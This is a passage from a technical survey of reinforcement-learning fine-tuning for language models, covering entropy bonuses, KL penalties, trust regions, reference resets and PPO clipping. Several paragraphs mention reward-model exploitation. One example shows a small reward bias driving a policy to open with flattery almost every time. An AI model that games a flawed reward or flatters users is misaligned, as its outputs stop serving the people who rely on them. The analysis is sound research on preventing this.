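Xu's proposition covers the soft, or maximum-entropy, objective. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the discounted sum of reward plus α times entropy over all future steps. An action is then worth more if it leads to states where the policy can be random without losing much reward. Language-model training usually uses a simpler method, which averages the policy's entropy over the tokens of answers already sampled, adds α times that average to the training objective, and leaves entropy out of the returns. The entropy term in *EPO* has this form.

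The proposition doesn't cover this one-step bonus, which leads to a different policy. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) shows that at a fixed point of entropy-regularized policy gradient training, the policy is a softmax of its own advantages, with temperature α. An action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. Because the advantages depend on the policy, the policy appears on both sides of the fixed-point equation, which can have more than one solution.

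Suppose that A earns 0.02 and leads back to the same choice, while B earns nothing and ends the episode, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 as before. If the policy chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99p), because p also determines how long the rewards continue. At p = 63%, A is worth 0.053, and the softmax gives 63% again. At p close to 100%, A is worth about 2, and the softmax again gives almost 100%. Gradient training reaches the lower solution from any start below about 93% and the higher one from any start above it. If the reward for A is instead 0.0075, the higher solution is about 99.9% A. If the reward then falls to 0.0074, that solution disappears and the policy drops from about 99.9% A to 54%. A bound of 500 times the reward change would have limited the shift to 0.05.

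The soft objective has a single optimum in this example, and it changes smoothly with the reward. But the policy chooses A 97% of the time even if A earns nothing, because continuing gives it more chances to collect entropy. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found failures of this kind in tasks with episodes that end. In a large set of experiments, they compared soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for the soft objective, with a variant that leaves entropy out of the values and uses it only when improving the policy. The variant did as well or better, which is a practical reason to use it even though it lacks the soft objective's guarantee.

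The two versions differ in how they compute the value of a state. One uses the smoothed maximum, which changes by at most as much as an action's value does. The one-step bonus uses the average of the action values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. Raising one action's value raises this average both directly and by shifting probability toward the action. With two actions, the average can change by up to 1.1 times as much as the action's value. With one good token and 99,999 worthless ones, the factor reaches about 3.5. If answers have a maximum length, one can compute the policy backward from the last token, so there is only one solution, but the magnification can still compound over several tokens. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes replacing the weighted average with mellowmax, which is the smoothed maximum minus α·ln n. This is exactly the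 value of a state under a KL penalty toward uniform.

*Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that policy gradient on the soft objective converges to the optimum exponentially fast. The proof assumes exact gradients, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and features that can represent the value function. None of these assumptions holds for a neural network trained with sampled gradients.

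### Uniform text as an anchor

The uniform distribution is a sensible starting point in the two-answer example, where it means 50/50, but for a language model it produces random text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats per token. Ordinary writing has far less. In the stable runs of *EPO*, the entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3 per token. A policy with an entropy of 1 nat per token has a KL divergence from uniform of 10.5 nats per token, or about 3,150 nats over a 300-token answer.

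Suppose good answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and that about e^300 of the 10^1500 possible 300-token strings are good answers, which amounts to 1 nat of freedom per token. Under the soft objective without discounting, the optimal policy gives good answers 99% of the time only if α is at most 0.000317. At α = 0.00032, fewer than one answer in a trillion is good, because the entropy bonus outweighs the entire reward.

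With a KL penalty toward a reference that already gives good answers 10% of the time, the policy can reach the same 99% rate of good answers with β as high as 0.147, which is more than 400 times the largest workable α. At those settings, the sensitivity constants are about 1.7 for the KL penalty and 790 for the entropy bonus. Both methods have the same formula for smoothness, but the entropy bonus can provide very little smoothness before the text becomes incoherent.

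*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves a general bound on the loss of reward, in which the same quantity appears. One term of the bound is α times the difference between the log of the number of possible answers and the log of the number of optimal ones. In the 300-token example, this term is 0.32 at α = 0.0001 and 3.2 at α = 0.001, while the reward is at most 1. In the paper's synthetic test with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but gave no gain when fewer were.

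Real training runs start from a pretrained model and stop long before the policy becomes uniform, so these figures for the optimum overstate the damage in a short run. At first, a little probability leaks to tokens that make no sense. *TRE* (2026) argues that this leak is much more harmful in long chains of reasoning, where a single wrong token can invalidate everything after it. If 0.1% of the probability leaks at each token, 97% of 32-token answers contain no such tokens, but only 60% of 512-token answers do. In *TRE*'s experiments, a bonus with α = 0.0001 helped significantly at a horizon of 32 and no longer helped at 512.

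### Entropy bonuses in language-model training

Developers usually add an entropy bonus to prevent entropy collapse, in which reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on a few answers. According to Shen, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that entropy falls quickly as accuracy rises, and that accuracy levels off once the entropy is gone. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a fitted relation, R = −a·exp(H) + b, between performance R and entropy H. On this curve, performance can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. Shen's explanation for the plateau is that, for a softmax policy, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy, so a policy with no entropy stops learning even if it hasn't found the best answers.

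A plain entropy bonus has done little to improve performance. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics tasks stayed the same across different bonus sizes. Shen found minimal gains from adding a bonus to GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. With a constant coefficient, entropy was steady at first but fluctuated widely after step 200, while performance stopped improving. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coefficient of 0.05 destabilized training, and shows that a bonus can push the policy to a uniform distribution.

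*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of one group's training runs, goes further and claims that a constant bonus has no stable setting. In those runs, a small coefficient let entropy collapse and a large one turned the output into noise. A value that worked at step 50 could be too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. The claim is plausible as a description of training, given how narrow the margin was in the 300-token example, but it is too strong if taken literally, because the soft objective has a stable optimum at every α. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results from other groups both with and without entropy bonuses and calls their role in language models unclear. Much of this evidence comes from recent preprints, which Taricco treats as emerging observations rather than consensus.

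Several groups have changed the bonus instead of dropping it. Shen's method, AEnt, computes a clamped entropy over only the most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. If 20 tokens remain, the maximum entropy is 3 nats instead of 11.5, and the bonus no longer rewards giving probability to nonsensical tokens. In the synthetic test, the clamped bonus helped even where the plain bonus did not. AEnt also raises the coefficient when entropy is too low and lowers it when entropy is too high. Shen reports consistent improvements over the baselines on mathematics benchmarks, including for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 7,500 problems. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes an adaptive coefficient, because a fixed one does not adjust as entropy changes during training. The paper adds that computing the plain bonus exactly takes a lot of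 memory when the vocabulary is large.

Xu and colleagues found that entropy in multi-turn agents oscillated instead of collapsing. Their method combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on tokens whose entropy strays too far from the average of earlier training steps. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, adding the method to PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on familiar kinds of task from 38.4% to 96.8%. Adding it to GRPO raised the rate only from 81.6% to 83.8%, so much of the gain with PPO may reflect a weak baseline. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, one of the two success measures fell from 95.8% to 85.4% when the method was added to PPO.

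These changes weaken the case for a sensitivity bound even where they improve training, because the bound needs a fixed reference and a fixed coefficient. Clamped entropy pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution over its own top tokens, so two slightly different rewards can lead to different sets of tokens and therefore different references. The smoothing penalty of Xu and colleagues is not fixed either, because it depends on the whole history of the run.

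An adaptive coefficient can reintroduce the jump seen in a pure maximizer. Suppose a controller holds the entropy of the two-answer policy at 0.33 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 split. As the reward gap shrinks, the controller has to lower α in proportion to keep the split. The policy therefore answers A 90% of the time when A's reward is higher by any amount, and 10% of the time when B's is. Shen's method sets a lower limit, α_min, on the coefficient, which would remove the jump in this example. Near a tie, α would stay at α_min, and the sensitivity constant would be 1/(4α_min).

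## Trust regions, hard KL limits and references that move

The bound on the Gibbs policy assumes a fixed coefficient and a fixed reference. Many methods vary one or both during training. The best-known example is a trust region, which limits how far each update may move the policy from its previous version.

### TRPO and its improvement bound

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the standard trust-region algorithm. TRPO addresses the problem that, in tasks with many steps, a policy's early actions affect which states come later, so data collected with the old policy cover the wrong states for judging a new one.

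The new policy's return (its total discounted reward) exactly equals the old policy's return plus the old policy's advantages, summed over the states and actions that the new policy encounters. Nobody knows those states in advance, so TRPO estimates the new return using the states that the old policy visited. At the old policy, this estimate has the right value and slope, so a small enough step that raises the estimate also raises the return.

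To determine how small the step must be, Schulman and colleagues prove a lower bound. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage. Then

new return ≥ local estimate − 4γ·A_max·d²/(1−γ)².

Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound for policies that mix the old policy with another one, and Schulman and colleagues extended it to all policies. Since squared total variation distance never exceeds KL divergence, the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in place of d². *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds whichever policy comes first in the divergence.

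The right-hand side is a lower bound on the new policy's return. For the old policy, d is zero and the bound equals the actual return. Therefore, if developers pick the policy with the highest bound at each update, the return never falls.

With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the deduction is 39,600·d², while the estimate can rise by at most 200·d, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if d is below about 0.005. Steps this small are impractical, so TRPO instead maximizes the local estimate subject to a limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. TRPO therefore loses the guarantee of improvement, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the size of the limit still bounds how much return an update can lose. In the experiments by Schulman and colleagues, the return still tended to rise steadily.

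For language models trained without discounting, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of the bound for answers of at most T tokens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the deduction is 2T(T−1)·d². For 300 tokens, it exceeds 1, the entire range of the reward, once d is above 0.0024. They also prove a version that deducts four times the total variation distance summed over the tokens of an average answer. This version is tighter for long answers, but the estimated gain is at most twice the same sum, so it can only limit how much worse an update makes the policy and never guarantees an improvement.

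### What the improvement bound leaves open

The improvement bound applies to one fixed reward function and doesn't limit how differently the policy would behave under a slightly different reward. If the policy makes only one choice, there are no later states to misestimate, so the local estimate of return is exact and the bound subtracts nothing for error. The update with the highest guaranteed return is then the policy that always picks the highest-reward action. This update never lowers the measured reward, but no constant bounds how much the policy changes when the reward changes.

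The deduction doesn't make the policy respond smoothly in longer tasks either, because A_max is proportional to the rewards. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 also divides the estimated gain and the deduction by 1,000, so the same policy is still the best. A KL penalty with a fixed β doesn't shrink with the rewards, so it outweighs small differences between them.

The guarantee also covers only the reward that training measures, so it doesn't rule out overoptimisation of a reward model.

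### The jump under a hard limit

A hard KL limit restricts the policy to a fixed set, such as all policies within 0.1 nats of the reference. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy in the set is best. So if two reward functions lead to different policies, dividing both by a million makes the rewards almost identical but leaves the policies as far apart as before. Dividing by a large enough number pushes the ratio of policy change to reward change above any constant L, so no sensitivity constant exists. This holds for any fixed set of allowed policies and any measure of distance between policies.

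With two answers and a limit of 0.1 nats around the 50/50 reference, the policy answers A 72% of the time if A's reward is higher and 28% of the time if B's is. A change in the gap from one billionth to minus one billionth therefore moves the policy by 0.44 in total variation distance. (TRPO puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, which makes the two values 71% and 29%.)

The policy at the limit is still a Gibbs policy, but its coefficient depends on the rewards. Reaching 72% requires a gap of 0.94·β, so a gap of 0.1 implies β = 0.106 and a gap of 0.001 implies β = 0.00106. For small limits in general, the implied coefficient is approximately

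β ≈ (standard deviation of the reward under the reference) / √(2 × limit).

A policy under a hard KL limit therefore changes more smoothly with reward than one without a limit. Suppose the reference gives three answers equally often, and two of them tie for best while the third scores clearly lower. A policy that purely maximizes reward jumps when the tie breaks. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the policy can't stop giving the third answer, so the standard deviation of its reward stays well above zero, and the policy changes smoothly through the tie. It jumps only where all the answers that the reference can give have the same reward.

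If the limit applies to an average over many prompts, as in the practical version of TRPO, a tie on a single prompt is also harmless, because all the prompts share one coefficient, β. With 100 two-answer prompts, 99 of which have a reward gap of 1, limiting the average divergence to 0.1 nats gives a β of about 1.05. If the gap on the remaining prompt goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the probability of answer A on that prompt falls only from 50.02% to 49.98%. The policy jumps only if the reward gaps vanish on all prompts together.

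This happens at the stable point of the two-answer refitting loop, where both answers deserve the same score and the gap between them is zero. With a hard KL limit of 0.1 nats, the policy alternates between choosing A 72% and 28% of the time, however weak the feedback c is. The loop converges under a fixed KL penalty whenever β exceeds c/2.

Some recent work treats this insensitivity to scale as a benefit. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty proportional to the size of a token's advantage. The optimal probability for each sampled token is then its old probability plus a fixed amount if the advantage is positive, or minus that amount if it is negative. If that amount is 0.2 and the old probability is 0.5, an advantage of 0.001 gives 0.7 and an advantage of −0.001 gives 0.3. Weighting the penalty this way worked better in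 their experiments, which they attribute to a boundary that doesn't depend on the reward scale. This can help a single training run because developers don't have to retune the penalty for each new reward scale, but it also prevents the penalty from damping the policy's response to small reward changes.

### Adjusting β to hit a KL target

Developers can also keep the penalty and vary its coefficient. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β. The controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, and clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error, so each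 update changes β by at most 2%.

Suppose the target is 0.1 nats in the two-answer example, and a refit shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.001. The policy moves back toward 50%, the divergence falls below the target, and the controller lowers β until the policy answers A 72% of the time again. If the gap then changes sign, the policy switches to answering A 28% of the time, as it does under a hard limit. The controller only adds a delay, because lowering β a hundredfold takes about 230 corrections. A run of 2 million episodes has time for that, since it has almost 2,000 batches of 1,024, the size that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. A minimum value for β would restore a sensitivity constant, but the divergence would then stay below the target near a tie.

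In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also refitted the reward model 19 times while the policy was training, each time on all the labels collected so far. On a summarization task, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a reward model fitted only once. This is good evidence that refitting helps, but the experiment didn't test whether the reward model settles. They also rescaled the reward model to a variance of 1 under the reference. Like the normalization in GRPO, this enlarges small reward differences even if β is constant.

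Retuning β by hand can have the same effect as a controller. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing the coefficient ad hoc "to target a KL range we deemed reasonable", with a value of 0.02 in most runs. Keeping β at 0.02 through every refit would give a sensitivity constant of 12.5, but retuning it after each refit to get the same divergence would remove that constant.

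### Penalties toward the previous policy

Suppose instead that β stays fixed, but each round penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy. If the reward stays the same for K rounds, applying the Gibbs formula K times gives

π_K(a) = π_0(a)·exp(K·r(a)/β) / Z,

where π_0 is the starting policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the same formula, with η for 1/β. It is the policy that a fixed reference π_0 would produce with a coefficient of β/K.

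For example, let A's reward be 0.01 higher than B's, with β = 0.1 and a 50/50 start. With a fixed reference, the policy answers A with probability 0.525, however many rounds developers run. With a reference that follows the policy, the probability after 100 rounds is 0.99995. The sensitivity constant over K rounds is then K/(4β), which is 250 here, compared with 2.5 for the fixed reference. A small but persistent bias in the reward model, such as 0.01 extra for a flattering opening line, could therefore lead the policy to open with flattery almost every time.

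Each round on its own still obeys the original bound of tanh(s/(4β)). But the previous policy already reflects every earlier reward, so the same reward model can now lead to different data, which the basic convergence theorem assumes cannot happen.

This memory helps in some loops. In the two-answer loop with a moving reference, each round adds gap/β to the current log-odds of A, whereas a fixed reference would compute them afresh. The gap always favors the less common answer, so each round corrects part of the imbalance. The loop converges to exactly 50% from any starting policy if β exceeds c/4, which is half the threshold for a fixed reference. With c = 1 and β = 0.3, a policy that starts at 99.5% A ends at 50%. With a fixed reference of 99.5% A and β = 0.25, it settled at about 89%.

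The memory is harmful in other loops, for example if annotators come to prefer whichever answer they see more often, so that the gap is +c(2p − 1). The policy still returns to 50% if the reference is fixed at 50/50 and β is above c/2. If the reference moves, any initial imbalance grows, whatever the value of β, until the policy almost always gives the same answer.

Rock-paper-scissors behaves similarly. If the reference follows the policy, repeated best replies spiral away from the uniform mix at every β, whereas with a fixed reference they do so only when β is below about 0.29. A larger β only slows the spiral, and at β = 1 the distance from the uniform mix still grows by about 4% per round.

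Developers could use both penalties at once, with coefficient β₀ toward the original model and β₁ toward the previous policy. After many rounds on a constant reward, the policy approaches the Gibbs policy for the original reference and β₀ alone, so the long-run sensitivity constant is 1/(4β₀). The two-answer loop with negative feedback converges if β₀ + 2β₁ exceeds c/2. When c = 1, the loop converges with β₀ = 0.05 and β₁ = 0.25, whereas the fixed penalty alone would need a coefficient above 0.5. The penalty toward the previous policy damps the oscillation without changing where the loop settles.

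### Reference resets in language-model training

Several recent training recipes occasionally reset the reference to the current policy. Huang and colleagues name ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, and DeepSeek's models as examples. They argue that the method behind the Kimi models implicitly resets the reference too.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each 400-step stretch reached its exact optimum on an unchanging reward, ten stretches would have the same effect as keeping the reference fixed and using a coefficient of 0.0001.

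In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs with β = 0.0001. It reset the reference and the optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than at a fixed interval. For instance, it did so after the first run, when training had become unstable, and twice more during the sixth and seventh runs. Because the timing depends on validation scores, a slight change in the reward could shift when a reset happens and so change the reference used in all later training.

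The stated reason for these resets is that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and held back further learning. The formula for the exact optimum doesn't explain this, because at β = 0.0001 even 100 nats of divergence add a penalty of only 0.01 units of reward. The cause probably lies in the training process, where gradients are sampled and the policy is far from the optimum.

Huang and colleagues construct a theoretical problem in which the base model gives a best answer with probability at least one in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients, drives that probability close to zero for a long time while the average reward rises. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this if the penalty is weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy. A stronger penalty would limit the collapse but keep the policy close to the base model and well short of the best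 reward.

Resets allow a strong penalty in every round because the small improvements add up. If the base model gives a best answer with probability 1/6 on every prompt, K exact rounds bring the expected reward to within β·ln(6)/K of the maximum. At β = 1, about 180 rounds bring it to within 0.01. A fixed reference would need β = 0.0056 for the same guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds suffice if their errors are small, although their full results for PPO-like algorithms assume a simplified policy with fixed features.

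This result is a good argument for resets when the reward is reliable, as with mathematics problems that a program can check, but a reason for caution when the reward is learned. The theory assumes a fixed reward and treats any answer with the highest score as a best answer, including one that exploits an error in the reward model. Resets optimize more strongly because they lower the effective coefficient, which also raises the sensitivity constant.

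Song and Zhu (2026) tested the accumulation formula on a trained model in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model two simple tasks, choosing the next of 8 safety tests or the next of 12 steps in a physics problem, and trained it for eight rounds with a new reference each round. With β = 0.375, exact optimization would give an effective coefficient of 0.375/8, or 0.047, after the last round. The fitted coefficients were 3.04 and 3.45 times as large, about 0.14 and 0.16. Eight rounds of training therefore moved the policy about as far as two or three rounds of exact optimization would.

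With the fitted coefficients, the formula predicted the changes in the model's choices fairly well (correlations of 0.76 and 0.89). But the fit assumes that the effective coefficient falls in proportion to 1/K, so it supports that pattern less strongly than a direct test would. The tasks also have far fewer options than open-ended writing.

In RLHF, the path of training seems to matter as well as the optimum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that round i of training with resets has the same optimum as training with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/i, but resets worked better in their experiments. They explain that resets steer training toward flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model is more accurate. This could make resets less risky in practice than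 the formula suggests, but it doesn't bound the response to a change in the reward.

A reference can also move gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy as its reference, so each update mixes in a little of the current policy. In the two-answer example, suppose the reference keeps 99% of its log-odds at each update and takes 1% from the policy's. With a gap of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the policy answers A 55% of the time after 100 updates, but more than 99.99% of the time after 10,000. A moving average alone only slows the accumulation. If every reference instead gave a fixed weight w to the original model's log-odds and the rest to the previous policy's, the effective coefficient would never fall below w·β. With w = 0.1, the policy would level off at 73% A.

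### How wide an oscillation can be

A hard KL limit around a fixed reference still limits how far the policy can swing. If every round's policy stays within κ nats of the reference, each is within √(κ/2) of it in total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. The policies from any two rounds are then at most √(2κ) apart. For κ = 0.1 this bound is 0.45, and the two-answer loop comes close to it by alternating between 72% and 28%. Halving this bound requires a κ one quarter as large.

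The limit also keeps the reward models close together. By the same steps as in the convergence theorem, the parameters from any two refits differ by at most (ℓ/m)·Δ·√(2κ), where Δ is the largest distance between two data points. In the two-answer loop, this bound is 0.45·c and the actual distance is 0.44·c. The proof uses no sensitivity constant, so the bound holds even if the policy jumps at every refit.

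A hard limit and a fixed penalty also work well together. With c = 1 and β = 0.25, the two-answer policy alternates between about 98% and 2% under the penalty alone. Adding a limit of 0.1 nats narrows the swing to between 72% and 28%. If β is above c/2, the loop converges with or without the limit.

This guarantee requires a fixed reference. If each update may move 0.1 nats from the previous policy, a constant preference for A raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 72%, 90% and then 99.9% in three updates. The guarantee also requires a small limit. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues targeted a KL of 8 nats, which is enough for the policy to give only a kind of answer that the reference gives once in 3,000 samples. Two policies could both stay within that limit and have no answers in common.

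## Why PPO clipping does not bound the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual substitute for a trust region in language-model training. Schulman and others published it in 2017 because TRPO's second-order calculations required too much computation for large networks. PPO's objective stops rewarding a change in a sampled token's probability once the change passes a set size. This removes one cause of further change, but PPO sets no explicit limit on divergence, so the policy can still move further.

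### The clipped objective

Let ρ be the current policy's probability for a sampled token, divided by the probability under the policy that generated the data. Let adv be the token's estimated advantage and h the width of the clipping range, often 0.2. For each sampled token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ·adv, clip(ρ, 1 − h, 1 + h)·adv),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Training averages this quantity over all sampled tokens and usually takes several gradient steps on the same data. With h = 0.2, each token's own gradient has the following effect on its probability.

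| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises it | Raises it | None |
| Negative advantage | None | Lowers it | Lowers it |

Because of the minimum in the formula, the gradient still corrects a ratio that has moved in the wrong direction, for instance when a token with a positive advantage has become less likely. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) also tested clipping without the minimum, which removes these corrections, and found that it performed extremely badly.

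The objective is flat where clipping applies. In the two-answer example, let the old policy be 50/50, with an advantage of +1 for A and −1 for B. If the new policy answers A with probability p, the clipped objective rises to 0.2 at p = 60% and stays there for all higher p. A policy that always answers A therefore scores the same as one that answers A 60% of the time. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) makes the general point that the best parameters for the clipped objective can lie anywhere in the flat region, including far outside the intended trust region.

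Where training stops depends on the optimizer. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that all ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not change the first gradient step. Suppose the two-answer policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of A crosses 60% on the ninth step and stops at 61%. With a learning rate of 10, it reaches 99.3% on the first step. The gradient is zero there too, so later steps do not bring the policy back.

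### Movement after clipping

A clipped token contributes no gradient, but other tokens' gradients can still change its probability because all tokens share the same parameters. Suppose increasing one parameter raises the log-odds of token A equally on two prompts. A starts at 50% probability on one prompt and 4.7% on the other, and training has sampled it on both, each time with a positive advantage. The ratio on the less likely prompt reaches 1.2 first, and clipping removes that prompt's gradient. The other prompt's gradient keeps increasing the parameter until A reaches 60% there, where its ratio is also 1.2. By then, the ratio on the less likely prompt has reached 1.46.

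Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step pushes a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the same direction as that token's own gradient. In a count over a million samples, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum can add to the effect because they keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

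Clipping also depends only on the probabilities of sampled tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and training samples the first. If its probability stays at 0.2 while the others go to 0.0001 and 0.7999, the sampled ratio is exactly 1, but the policy has moved by 0.4 in total variation distance and the KL divergence (old policy first) is about 3 nats. This divergence grows without limit as the second token's new probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen with three or more discrete actions, and with continuous actions under a Gaussian policy.

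The theorem describes how far the policy can move within the ratio limit, and training may move it far less. When there are few actions and many samples, most of the likely actions appear in the data, and the limit applies to each of them. Language models are much less protected in this way because sampled answers to the same prompt soon diverge, so at most positions the data contain only one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

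### Ratios and divergences in practice

Most of the early measurements come from robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks, although the upper limit of the clipping range was 1.2. They cite *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) for the earlier observation that ratios leave this range.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the largest ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies on a task with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit under PPO, but the average divergence stayed well controlled compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. So a few actions moved far while the policy as a whole moved moderately. (By Pinsker's inequality, an average of 0.07 nats still allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.19.)

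They also compared standard PPO with a version that used the same clipping but lacked implementation details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The divergence kept rising in the stripped-down version, whereas in standard PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. Clipping alone therefore did not determine how far the policy moved.

Later experiments suggest that small steps, more than clipping, kept the new policy close to the old one. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and used a small learning rate, and the average divergence stayed within a trust region on all eight MuJoCo tasks. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that PPO consistently broke the ratio limit with ten passes over each batch but stayed within it with one. A plain policy gradient without clipping also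 stayed within the limit.

Wang and colleagues proposed fixing PPO's clipping with an objective that pushes the policy back once it leaves the trust region, which they define by KL divergence instead of the sampled ratio. They report better performance and sample efficiency than PPO. Computing the full divergence is practical for a robot with a few joints, but doing so at every token of a language model takes a great deal of memory.

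### One token as an estimate of the whole distribution

Qi and colleagues explain the problem in language models through the identity

TV(old, new) = ½ × average of |ρ − 1|,

where the average is over tokens from the old policy. PPO limits |ρ − 1| for one sampled token, so it uses a single draw in place of the average. If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1. One sampled ratio within that range guarantees nothing similar.

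How much probability can move before PPO clips a token depends heavily on how likely the token was under the old policy. If a token's probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though less than 0.01 of probability has moved. PPO doesn't clip a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a move of 0.19, because its ratio of 0.808 is above the usual lower limit of 0.8. The combined probability of the other tokens has then risen from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, but the old policy samples one of them only 1% of the time, so PPO rarely clips them.

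Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's clipping with a rule that blocks a token's update when the estimated divergence at its position exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.1, this rule allows the move from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks the move to 0.80. A version that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about as well.

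Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach 100% accuracy on them. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores. The collapses happened even though the learning rates were very low, so the robot results don't carry over directly. The difference from the robot results probably arises because one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. In the failed runs, this mismatch grew during training.

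A small number of updates caused most of the instability. In an unstable training method, Qi and colleagues blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a bad answer. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them stabilized training. Training remained unstable when they raised the threshold to 0.8.

The limits on rare tokens, by contrast, seem to have slowed learning. In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the old policy worked best and made training considerably more efficient. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning but led to entropy collapse, and removing only the upper limit gave little gain.

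In larger tests on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher mathematics scores than a version of GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. It also increased the score assigned by a learned reward model faster and further, which could mean that it exploits that model's errors sooner.

### Small changes over a long answer

Even if clipping kept every token's ratio, sampled or not, between 0.8 and 1.2, the ratio for a 100-token answer could be as high as 1.2^100, about 83 million, or as low as 0.8^100, about one five-billionth. This is because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

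These are extremes for individual answers, but the overall distribution can also move a long way. Suppose a model makes 100 choices between a formal and a casual word, and a single update raises the probability of the formal word from 50% to 60% for each choice. Every ratio is then exactly 1.2 or 0.8, but the share of answers with at least 56 formal words rises from 14% to 82%. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.1 for each word but 0.69 for the whole answer, and over 300 choices it is 0.92. Later updates can add to this change.

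The same effect is why the improvement bound of Qi and colleagues subtracts 2T(T − 1)·d², where d is the largest total variation distance at any token. The local estimate counts each token's change separately, so its error comes from pairs of tokens that change together. An answer of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds at most 4d² to the error.

Qi and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance between whole answers is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token. Using this bound to keep the whole-answer distance below 0.1 over 300 tokens would require an average of about 0.00033 per token. If clipping held for every token in the vocabulary, h would have to be about 0.00067 instead of 0.2. DPPO limits a better quantity at each token, but the bound still grows with length. With the threshold of 0.2 that Yao and colleagues use to illustrate DPPO, the probability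 of the formal word could rise from 50% to 70% at every choice.

### What the recent repairs limit

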